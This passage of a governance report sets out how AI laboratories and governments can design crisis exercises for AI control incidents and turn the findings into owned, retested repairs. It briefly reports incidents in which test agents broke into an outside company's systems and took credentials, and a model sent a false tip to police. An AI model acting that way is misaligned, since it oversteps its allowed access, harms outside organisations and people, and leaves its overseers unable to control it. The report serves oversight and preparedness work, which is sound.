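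Players should have the same authority in the exercise as in their jobs. Deputies are easier to schedule and may speak more freely when their boss is away, but a deputy who plays the boss can hide a gap in authority. If the head of research can't come, the deputy should play as a deputy. The group may then discover that nobody present can stop an AI agent, which could also happen in a real incident on a weekend.

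Vykopal and colleagues found that teams of three worked best for students, because in larger teams some members stopped contributing. Downes-Martin and colleagues limited their working groups to eight for a similar reason, while RAND seats 10 to 16. These numbers all come from experience, and the right size depends on how many people the real decision involves. Organisers should invite people who may hold influential posts later. Downes-Martin and colleagues complain that organisers often choose players for their past expertise instead.

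The laboratory's own staff know how its systems fail, but they have more to lose than outsiders by embarrassing it. A sensible compromise is to have one of its engineers write the technical details in secret and someone outside the management chain lead the control team. The sponsor should do neither. Downes-Martin and colleagues advise against letting sponsors judge the outcome or play on the side whose plan is under test, and suggest having them play the enemy instead. A control incident may have no human enemy, but the sponsor could play the organisation that the agent broke into, and would probably remember having to wait an hour for the laboratory to return a call.

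### Judging, recording and repeating

Control can judge the players' moves freely or by fixed rules. Free judgement is better for handling surprises, but critics can then claim the result was rigged, as General LeMay did with Sigma. If control writes the rules down and the sponsor approves them before play, a critic has to say which rule is wrong. A laboratory exercise needs only a few rules, such as one that the agent enters another outside system for every 20 minutes it keeps running. Control can use its judgement for anything the rules don't cover, and should record each ruling with a reason.

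The rules must also say what happens when players fail to act. Vykopal and colleagues found this the hardest part for designers, who naturally think about how the story unfolds. If players miss a step the designer considered obvious, the next event never comes and the exercise stalls. If control has to change something during play, Bartels advises explaining the reason to the players, who may otherwise lose faith in the exercise.

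A full transcript is the best record, as the Sigma papers show, but people choose their words more carefully when they are being recorded. Company lawyers may also worry that the transcript will turn up in a lawsuit. A timed log is a reasonable compromise. It should list each decision, who made it, the reason in the player's own words, any objection and any missing information. Players should also write down their view of the draft rule before the exercise and again at the end, before anyone speaks. Comparing the two answers shows whose mind changed, which is usually impossible to work out later.

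The exercise report should link each finding to the moment in play that produced it. Downes-Martin and colleagues warn that some reports credit players with conclusions that did not come from play. The report should also describe the exercise's design, since readers may want to apply the findings to a different problem.

Repeating a scenario with different people shows which problems depend on who was in the room. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between its four sessions to sharpen the discussion. The changes probably improved the later sessions but made them harder to compare with the first. Most of the work goes into the first version, so repeating it takes fairly little effort. People who have already played need a new scenario, or they will remember the answers. Nobody has established how often an exercise should be repeated, but a laboratory has good reason to repeat one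 whenever it gives a new model more freedom to act or the people with authority change.

### A four-hour exercise for a laboratory

The following invented exercise tests the draft rule about who may stop an agent. The players are the engineer on duty, the heads of security and research, the chief lawyer, the manager responsible for customers, a press officer and the chief executive. They use their real contact lists. After a 15-minute briefing, the exercise runs in real time.

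| Clock | Inject | Decision forced | Who holds the authority | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:15 | A monitoring alert suggests that an agent in an internal test has logged in to an outside company's system | Stop the run, or watch it to learn more? | Head of research now; engineer on duty under the draft rule | Minutes until someone with authority stops the run |
| 0:50 | The outside company calls. It has traced an intruder to the laboratory and asks what the intruder took | What to confirm, and who will speak for the laboratory? | Head of security, with the chief lawyer | Minutes until the caller has a named contact and details it can use to defend itself |
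| 1:25 | Six hours of logs are missing, so nobody can tell whether other agents did the same | Stop every copy of the model, or only the known one? | Head of research | Share of the running copies that the players can list |
| 2:00 | A government official asks whether the incident is over and wants an answer within 30 minutes | Report what is known now, or wait? | Chief executive | Minutes until the first report, and the number of false statements in it |
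| 2:35 | The public product uses the same model. A hospital group says it would need two days to switch to another | Withdraw the model, limit what it can do, or leave it running? | Chief executive | Minutes until a decision, and the share of dependent customers warned |

Play stops at 3:10, which leaves 50 minutes for discussion. Participants in the exercises that Vykopal and colleagues ran consistently wanted more time to talk afterwards than was scheduled.

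Several of these injects are based on the events of July 2026. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI says that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced an attack, to ask as a customer whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a test, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. The two companies realised that they might be investigating the same incident only when they compared their findings. The caller in the exercise should therefore know some facts that the players lack, and the players should have to ask for them.

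The measure for the missing logs comes from the same report. A laboratory can't stop every copy of a model if it doesn't know where they all are. OpenAI quickly stopped the test, and by 23 July its staff had reported that everything running on that family of models was shut down. But they then discovered another version, which they shut down on 29 July.

The July alert came on a Sunday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week. To test this in the exercise, the controllers can keep the head of research out of the room for the first half hour, as if on a flight. Under the present rule, the engineer must then find someone else who can give the order.

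Control should adjust the injects to what the players do. If the agent is still running at 0:50, the caller reports a second break-in. If the players have already stopped it, the caller says the attack has ended and asks for proof.

An exercise in which stopping the agent is always right would unfairly favour the draft rule. The first two injects take only 70 minutes, so the laboratory could repeat that part with four groups of duty engineers. Two groups would follow the present rule and two would follow the draft. Under each rule, one group would face a real breach and the other a false alarm, in which a thief is using a customer's stolen password and the laboratory's own agent has done nothing wrong. Four sessions could show how each rule goes wrong, but they are far too few to estimate how often.

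*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early warning system for advanced AI, suggests similar measures for exercises, including the time taken to judge an alert's urgency, the length of an intrusion, and the quality of the company's disclosures. Players will tend to think that whatever time they took was reasonable, so the laboratory should set its targets beforehand. Its first target for stopping an agent could be 15 minutes, the time American nuclear plants have to notify the authorities, and it could revise that figure after the first session.

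These minutes measure how long people take to decide, but not whether the off switch works. To test the switch, the laboratory needs a drill in which an engineer actually stops a harmless run at an unannounced time.

### When the players are ministers

Ministers usually hear of an incident after other people have made the early decisions, so an exercise for a cabinet committee could begin after the government has questioned the AI company and received a partial answer. Ministers must then decide whether to accept the answer, demand access to the model, warn the public or order the company to withdraw the product.

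The best measure of the committee's response is whether it gives an order that rests on an existing legal power and names the agency that will use it. This matters more than how many minutes the committee takes. Bartels wants designers to set realistic limits on each department's authority and resources. A government lawyer on the control team can tell ministers when a power they want does not exist. Ministers could also spend the first ten minutes agreeing on a threshold for a national crisis, which the European officials lacked, and then see whether the scenario crosses it.

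RAND's short format suits busy ministers, but its second turn is fixed in advance. An organiser could write two versions of that turn, one for a committee that restricts the model and one for a committee that waits. This would take little extra work, and the players' choice would then affect what happens next in the exercise.

Designers should also tell players the downsides of every option. Smith and colleagues report that players in Robot Insurgency wanted estimates of how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society. A minister deciding whether to withdraw a model, for example, faces a harder and more realistic choice if she knows that doing so will interrupt work at 40 hospitals.

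### When laboratory and government play together

A joint exercise can test how a company and the state exchange information, which neither can rehearse alone. Such an exercise may involve many organisations. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Department took part alongside companies in an American exercise at Microsoft's offices in June 2024, and cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed, according to CyberScoop (2024).

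Officials can't reveal classified intelligence to everyone at the table, and a laboratory doesn't want its rivals to learn where its security is weak. Organisers usually keep the scenario confidential, which Axios described as standard practice for tabletop exercises, but organisations outside the room then learn nothing. CISA later put the scenario of its 2024 exercise on its website, which is a fair compromise. Using a fictional company and model also helps, because players can discuss a weakness without admitting that their own organisation has it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that allies could share a scenario library easily, since it describes threats and contains no intelligence.

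A laboratory may also fear that a regulator will use a poor performance against it, as opponents of the Shoreham nuclear plant did with its exercise. The laboratory and the regulator should agree in writing beforehand on who may see the record and for what purpose. That agreement shouldn't restrict disclosure of a real danger that someone discovers during the exercise.

An exercise with several laboratories also raises a competition law problem, because the law restricts how far rivals may coordinate commercial decisions. The American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Discussing which laboratory would be first to delay a product or withdraw a model would be riskier. The organisers can have a lawyer set limits on the discussion, or ask each laboratory to answer such questions privately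 to the exercise's control team.

The hardest thing to reproduce is the government's dependence on what the laboratory chooses to tell it. That dependence disappears if everyone hears the same briefing. Control should put the two groups in separate rooms, as the Berlin organisers did with their teams, give the laboratory facts that the government doesn't have, and let it decide what to pass on. Afterwards, control compares what the laboratory knew, what it told the officials and what they believed. Officials should also be able to check at least one claim, for instance by asking a government testing institute to examine the model. If the check takes longer than the exercise, they learn that they may not be able to verify such a claim in time during a real crisis.

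The exercise could also include customers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends exercises that test how well AI providers and the companies that use their models detect problems and coordinate. A real hospital manager, for example, would know better than the AI lab how long it takes to switch models.

### What predicts a good performance?

Researchers have begun to study this with data from exercises. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský et al., 2026) studied 76 participants, mostly students, in 23 teams in the Czech Republic and Estonia. Each exercise lasted about 90 minutes and used the same software as the exercises of Vykopal, a co-author of the paper. The teams worked through up to 18 tasks, such as investigating a suspicious address or advising the victim of an attack.

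The researchers rated the kind of thinking each task required on a six-step scale that runs from remembering a fact to creating something new. They then used the same scale to rate the most demanding thinking in the team's emails about that task. An exact match scored 0, a gap of one step scored 1, and a larger gap or no email scored 2. Each point multiplied the odds of completing the task by 0.65. A team with a 75% chance of success with an exact match would have about a 66% chance with a gap of one step.

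This fits a familiar failure, in which a team passes on information when it needs to make a judgement. But the ratings of thinking explained only about 4% of the variation in success, and differences between teams mattered more. The study also can't show that the mismatch caused the failures, because a task may have been hard for some other reason. It left out everything the players said aloud, and it measured success in the exercise, not in a later real incident.

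Predictions from the text of the emails and the record of players' actions were much better. When Borchers and colleagues combined the two, a statistical model ranked a completed task above a failed one about 80% of the time, compared with about 54% using only the ratings of thinking and 50% by guessing. The model offers little explanation of why a team failed, but the result is a good reason to have players send written orders and messages during an exercise, since an observer's general impression would miss much of this detail.

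### Signs of a badly designed exercise

Some faults are visible during the exercise, such as an absent player or a senior one who leaves after the opening remarks. Downes-Martin and colleagues asked how someone would design a wargame to deceive a decision-maker, and one of their answers was to keep that person away until the final briefing. They recommend recruiting senior leaders for specific roles instead of just inviting them.

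Another sign is that the players can't lose. The organisers may be protecting a plan, as in the later stages of Millennium Challenge, or the sponsor may be leading the team that has to succeed. Scenarios that nobody can win are less notorious but have a similar fault. Many players in Robot Insurgency thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so widely. Such a scenario can be a good argument for preparing earlier, but players learn little from it about which response is better. Organisers can check for both faults in a trial run by having two groups make opposite choices. If both reach the same ending, the players' decisions don't affect the outcome.

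The most common failure may be a good discussion that ends without a decision. For example, players agree that someone should contact the customers, but the next inject arrives before anyone has said who will do it. The facilitator should ask who is giving the order, to whom and by when. If nobody answers, control should treat the silence as a decision to change nothing, and let the agent keep running.

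Quick agreement can also be a bad sign, especially when the most senior person spoke first. Vykopal and colleagues want facilitators to slow the discussion down when this happens and draw out disagreement. They also warn that a facilitator who relies on software may not notice that a quiet group is stuck. A simple remedy is to have everyone write down a choice before the discussion starts and to let the most junior player speak first.

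## How should the findings be tied to decisions?

Before an exercise, whoever will make the pending decision should agree in writing what they would do in response to each result. Afterwards, one person has to fix each fault and a different person has to check that the fix works. The main American and European rules for AI developers don't require anyone to hold a crisis exercise or act on its findings, so for now laboratories would have to adopt most of these practices voluntarily.

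Without such an agreement, the results are only advice, as they are for the sponsors of Pentagon wargames. GAO reports that in February 2022 the deputy defence secretary ordered that any analysis officials present to the department's top leaders, including wargames, be transparent, robust and well designed. The order raises the standard for the games officials cite, but they can still leave out a game whose results they dislike.

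### From a finding to a decision

The link between an exercise and a decision can have six steps:

1. Name the decision and its owner. The sponsor writes down what is pending, when it is due and who will take it. In the invented laboratory exercise, the chief executive owns the decision on whether the engineer on duty may stop an AI agent, which is due in three weeks.
2. Agree which results will trigger action. The owner signs this before seeing the scenario. For example, if the players take more than 15 minutes to stop the agent, the laboratory will allow no long unsupervised runs until they succeed in a repeat.
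3. Record each finding with an owner, a deadline and a grade of severity. The owner should be one person with the money and authority to make the repair. The control team sets the grade, because the owner may want to play the fault down.
4. Answer rejected findings in writing. Anyone who rejects a finding has two weeks to give a reason and to say what they expect would happen in a real incident.
5. Test the repair again, using the measure that exposed the fault. Someone other than the owner runs the test.
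6. Report to someone outside the chain of command. This person sees the whole register, including late repairs and rejected findings.

Nobody has tested these steps together. The case for them rests on exercises that lacked one or more of them, and on American nuclear plants, which follow most of them and have a regulator that can close a plant.

The second step has to be done first because people judge a result differently once they know it. At the Midway rehearsal, Admiral Ugaki reduced the number of hits after the umpire had announced them. If he had signed a rule beforehand about what the loss of two carriers would mean for the plan, he could still have broken it, but everyone in the room would have known that he had.

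Requiring a written answer addresses the problem George Ball faced when his question about the Sigma game apparently got no reply. The American transport secretary already has to reply in writing within 90 days to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and to explain any refusal. A written reply may still be poor, but if a planner predicts in it that Hanoi will reduce its attacks within two months of the first bombing, colleagues can later check whether that happened.

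Retesting is easy to skip because the work already looks finished. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), the commentator Kathy Hsu argues that closing a ticket proves only that someone did something, and that the defence may be no better. She describes an exercise in which an analyst detects a stolen password but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account, and the warning sent to a federal partner lacks the technical evidence it needs. One team might call this a success because the alarm worked, while another would call it a failure because nobody stopped the intruder. The teams need to agree before the test on what counts as success.

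For a government's own exercises, the outside reader could be a national audit office or a legislative committee. An auditor can publicize a department's delay in acting on recommendations, but ending the delay usually takes someone who controls the budget or whose permission the department needs. The Pentagon accepted all of GAO's recommendations on wargames, but most were still open at the end of 2025.

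### A register of 20 findings

Suppose the laboratory's exercise produces 20 findings. Fifteen are minor, such as an outdated telephone number on a contact list. The other five are faults that could let a control incident continue or leave its victims unable to defend themselves, which the laboratory had decided beforehand to class as severe. Two months later the findings' owners report closing 16 of them, and the chief executive tells the board that the work is 80% complete.

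An auditor then retests the severe ones:

| Severe finding | Owner | Repair | Closed? | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer on duty waited 48 minutes for permission to stop a run | Head of research | New rule lets the engineer stop it | Yes | Passed in nine minutes |
| Players could list only 60% of the running copies of the model | Head of infrastructure | New inventory | Yes | Failed: it left out copies on rented computers |
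| The outside company waited 50 minutes for a named contact | Head of security | New emergency number | Yes | Failed: nobody answered on a Sunday |
| Six hours of logs were missing | Head of engineering | More storage on order | No | Not ready to test |
| The first report to the government contained a false statement | Chief lawyer | Second person checks each report | Yes | Passed: no false statements |

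Only two of the five severe findings pass, or 40%. The owners had closed four of those five and 12 of the 15 minor findings, which is 80% in both groups. The difference between 80% and 40% comes entirely from counting repairs that didn't work.

The 80% could mislead for a second reason. If the owners had closed all 15 minor findings and only one severe one, they would also have closed 16 out of 20. The same total could include anywhere from one to five severe findings, and since minor findings are usually quicker to fix, an owner who wants a good figure will start with those.

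The board would learn more from being told that, of five repairs for severe findings, two work, two have failed and one is unfinished. Rejected findings need a separate line, because if they counted as closed, the laboratory could complete its register by rejecting everything.

Even a pass is only modest evidence. If someone answers five test calls out of five, the true rate could still be as low as 55%, by the same arithmetic used for repeated games. Test calls take little effort, so the auditor can make 20 at odd hours. Repeating a test of the whole response takes much more, and the laboratory may have to settle for one or two passes.

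### What a delay rule would do

Suppose the laboratory plans to release a new model in two weeks. A rule that requires 75% of findings to be closed would allow the release, but a rule that every severe finding must pass a retest would delay it.

The three teams can work at the same time, so the wait depends on the slowest repair. If the telephone rota needs one week, the inventory three and the log storage eight, the release comes about six weeks late. That delay may prompt the head of engineering to find a way to get the storage sooner. FEMA would probably have held the session it postponed for lack of $15,000 if something its director cared about had depended on it.

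A stopgap can also shorten the delay if it passes the same test. The laboratory might run fewer agents at once so that its existing storage can hold complete logs.

The rule becomes stricter as the list of severe findings grows. If each repair independently has an 80% chance of passing its first retest, three repairs will all pass about half the time, and ten will all pass only 11% of the time. A laboratory that grades everything as severe will hardly ever release on schedule, and its executives will soon abandon the rule. They will also press the control team to grade real dangers as minor, so "severe" has to be defined before the exercise.

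Delay can also reduce safety, because customers keep using the old model while they wait and the new one may be harder to misuse. The person deciding should compare the two models as they are, including any faults they share. If the old model also has the problem of missing logs, delaying the new one does little to fix that, and the laboratory may need to restrict what the old one can do.

### Decisions inside a laboratory

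Each finding should be tied to the decision that exposes people to the fault. In the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. If an exercise shows that nobody can stop an agent quickly, the laboratory should restrict long internal runs straight away, whatever the release date. If it shows that a hospital would need two days to switch models, that matters for the release and for the plan to withdraw the model later.

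The laboratories could attach such conditions to rules they already have. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These frameworks set out the safeguards a model needed once it reached a given level of capability, named the bodies that decided, required documents such as capability reports, and included promises to withhold a model that lacked the safeguards. But they mostly concerned prevention inside one company. Mengesha found little in them about how a laboratory would coordinate with others after prevention had failed, and most AI exercises rehearse that coordination.

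A company could add a condition to its framework that no model moves to a higher level of autonomy unless the company has passed a stopping test and a contact test in the past six months. But the company writes its own framework and can rewrite it. Anthropic has said that it could lower a required safeguard if a competitor passed the same capability threshold without one. Such a condition may make commercial sense, but a competitor's behaviour is a poor basis for deciding whether a company's own engineers can find every copy of a model.

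Executives will usually own the decision. The federal guidance of October 2026 recommends that they take a more personal part in pausing and restarting projects, and that they hear about the risks first, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). But the executive who decides on a release often has the most to gain from it. The register should therefore go to directors who don't run the company, perhaps through the board committees that six companies have told the White House they will aim to set up.

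Directors meet a few times a year and can't check log storage themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests a permanent team whose work could include release gates, how staff raise problems, and the controls on overriding a safety decision. A company could staff the team itself, hire an outside firm or do both. Doing both seems best for retests, because an employee knows where the logs are and an outsider has less to lose by saying they are incomplete. The head of the team should report to the board, because people are reluctant to tell their own boss that a release must wait.

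Outside auditors can go further if the company lets them. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* argues that a laboratory should quickly reach a preliminary conclusion but not certify its own account as final. An independent evaluator needs secure access to the evidence, enough expertise to challenge the laboratory's interpretation, and the authority to recommend safeguards or refer the matter elsewhere. An auditor of exercise findings needs much the same. Access to the evidence matters because a polished summary would not have revealed that the inventory left out the rented computers.

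Critics quoted by CyberScoop say that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known non-profits, such as METR and Redwood Research, for audits, and ask why they don't use established cybersecurity firms. A firm that responds to break-ins for a living is well placed to test an emergency number or an off switch, but judging whether a model has hidden what it did takes people who study models. Because the laboratory pays the auditor in either case, their contract should allow overdue severe findings to go straight to the board, and management shouldn't be able to end the contract without telling the board why.

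### What the existing rules require

Four sets of rules and guidance bear most directly on AI developers:

| Rule or guidance | Is it binding? | Must a developer hold an exercise? | Must it correct what an exercise finds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US key practices, October 2026 | No | No, but they recommend it | No, though they recommend checks before restarting after an incident |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | No | Not specifically |
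| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | Only if the developer's own framework says so |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | No | Not specifically |

The American guidance is the only one of the four that recommends exercises outright. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST (the government's standards institute), NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. In a single sentence, it advises them to "run drills and simulations" covering detection, response, recovery and reporting, but it doesn't specify how often. It also refers to an item in NIST's general cybersecurity framework about using tests and exercises to identify improvements, though identifying an improvement doesn't ensure that it is made.

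Other practices supply several of the missing parts. Organisations should agree on indicators and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses, which an exercise register could also use. They should write a policy that sets out their intended responses to defined scenarios, much like a trigger agreed in advance, and work with independent auditors. The seventh practice, verifying and strengthening containment before letting agents resume, is very close to a delay rule, except that it follows a real incident. A laboratory could apply it after a failed exercise with little change.

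In a statement on 20 October, the NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices. Stronger guidance may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 participants about gaps in preparedness, lists an update to the institute's incident response guidelines as future work. NIST could easily use the update to recommend that every drill end in a list of corrections with owners and retests.

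Companies can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter promise to create, carry out and update a framework for managing the most serious risks. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) reproduces the text, in which signatories also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. A regulator could reasonably ask a company how it knows that its emergency plan works. An exercise would be a good answer, but the company could choose another.

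The code is more specific about evidence and reports. Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test their models, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says they must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting the model on the market. They must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. A company that has never practised may struggle to write an accurate report in two days, so the deadline gives it a reason to rehearse.

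California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they respond to critical safety incidents. It does not require developers to hold exercises, but a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and must not make materially false statements about its compliance. If a developer's framework said that severe exercise findings must pass a retest before a release, that promise would be legally enforceable. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, so the retest rule could cover internal use as well.

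The same provision gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. The penalty for breaking it is small for companies of this size. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. An earlier version of the bill would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties.

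SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly not qualify. An exercise that rehearsed only what the law covers would miss the kind of incident that occurred in 2026.

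New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the reporting time to 72 hours and gives rulemaking powers to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law requires safety plans, but the legislature dropped a requirement for outside audits from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

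The choice of department matters because the department already regulates how banks and insurers prepare for cyberattacks. Its rules require them to test their incident response plans at least once a year, with the staff and managers critical to the response, and to revise the plans as necessary. In September 2026 it also sent them guidance on risk assessments. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Risk Assessments* (2026) lists documentation and the use of assessments in later policies among the guidance's topics. The new office could use the requirement to test and revise plans as a model for AI developers, but New York's lawyers would need to determine whether the RAISE Act gives it enough power to do so.

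### Liability and secrecy

A laboratory's lawyers may object to keeping the register. If the model later causes harm, a plaintiff can use it to argue that the company knew about the missing logs and carried on. American rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury as proof of negligence, but they don't protect a company that recorded a fault before the injury and didn't fix it.

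The objection is sound, but mainly for faults that the company doesn't repair. A register showing that the company found a problem, fixed it in three weeks and tested the fix would help its defence. A company that avoided testing could also be blamed for not having tested. The risk is greatest for severe faults that are expensive to repair, and a lawyer will be most tempted to keep those off the register.

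Putting lawyers in charge of the exercise gives its findings only limited protection from disclosure in a lawsuit. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had commissioned it. The bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway, and the same applies to an exercise meant to improve operations. Keeping the findings legally confidential could also keep them from the engineers who have to act on them.

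Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by barring the use of a finding in lawsuits if the company fixed the problem by the deadline and passed a retest. California has taken a small step by exempting incident reports and assessments of internal risks from its public records law, but the exemption covers only the state's copies and would not stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own. IRMI, an insurance publisher, points out that individuals can't sue under New York's RAISE Act. They may still be able to sue for ordinary negligence.

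Publishing all the findings could help an attacker, for example by revealing that nobody answers the emergency number on Sundays. The full register should therefore go only to people who need it. A public summary can give the number of severe findings, how many passed a retest and how many are overdue. These figures would be of very little use to an attacker, and publishing them would have exposed the gap between 80% and 40%.

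The laboratory can publish the details of a finding once the repair works. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a fixed deadline could work here too, with extensions for slower repairs. Without a deadline, the laboratory can keep an embarrassing finding secret indefinitely by leaving it unrepaired. SB 53 has a useful rule for details that must stay secret. A developer that redacts its published documents must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

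Too much secrecy keeps findings from people who need them. British councils needed the lessons of Cygnus, but the government did not publish the report until October 2020, four years after the exercise and months after a newspaper had printed a leaked copy. A laboratory should tell its large customers about any finding that affects their plans, even if it doesn't tell the press.

### Rigid triggers and fast-moving models

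Executives dislike fixed triggers because they lose discretion. Mengesha argues that companies resist such triggers partly because ambiguity helps them deal with regulators and competitors, but also because a badly set trigger does harm. False alarms damage the trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while a trigger that is too lenient lets problems build up unseen.

Delaying a release only after two missed targets in a row, rather than after one, wrongly delays fewer well-prepared laboratories but also catches fewer badly prepared ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that a well-prepared laboratory would miss its 15-minute target in one exercise out of five through bad luck, and a badly prepared one would miss it in four out of five. If one miss delays a release, the rule wrongly delays 20% of well-prepared laboratories and catches 80% of badly prepared ones. If the rule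 requires two misses in a row, and the two results are independent, it wrongly delays only 4% but catches only 64%. Nobody knows the real rates, but a laboratory would want the one-miss rule where an undetected fault could hurt people outside the company.

A trigger can also force a decision without determining the outcome. After a missed target, the release would wait unless the chief executive signed an explanation and sent it to the board within two days. This allows for an exercise that went wrong for an unrelated reason, such as a fire alarm. The nuclear regulator's four-month limit worked in much the same way at Indian Point. Exceptions could become so routine that the trigger has no effect, so the board should see how many the chief executive has made.

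Triggers become more useful when other organisations know about them. Mengesha proposes a registry, run by a public authority, in which laboratories, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans for what they would do in a given scenario and what would trigger it. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts, and drills and real incidents would supply new scenarios. Companies could put up a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The scenarios could be public while the plans stayed restricted. Nobody has built such a registry. A company that could lose a bond would have good reason to file a trigger it never expects to meet, so an independent panel would have to reject such plans.

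The speed of AI development is a serious objection to any yearly cycle, including SB 53's minimum of one framework review a year. If a laboratory releases a model every three months but holds its exercise once a year, three out of four releases rely on an exercise passed with an older model. The newer models may act faster, work in larger groups or get around a control that worked before.

Findings go out of date at different rates. An agreement about who may stop a run can last until that person changes jobs, while an inventory of running copies may be wrong within a week. Each passing result should therefore have an expiry date, and certain changes should cancel it early. Hsu, in FedScoop, says new cloud services, altered permissions and adjusted alarms can undo a defence that worked before, and wants organisations to decide in advance which changes call for another test. For a laboratory,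 the list would include a more capable model, longer unsupervised runs and access to a new outside system.

Most retests concern a single fault, so they don't require a full exercise every month. For example, a manager can ring the emergency number on a Sunday in ten minutes.
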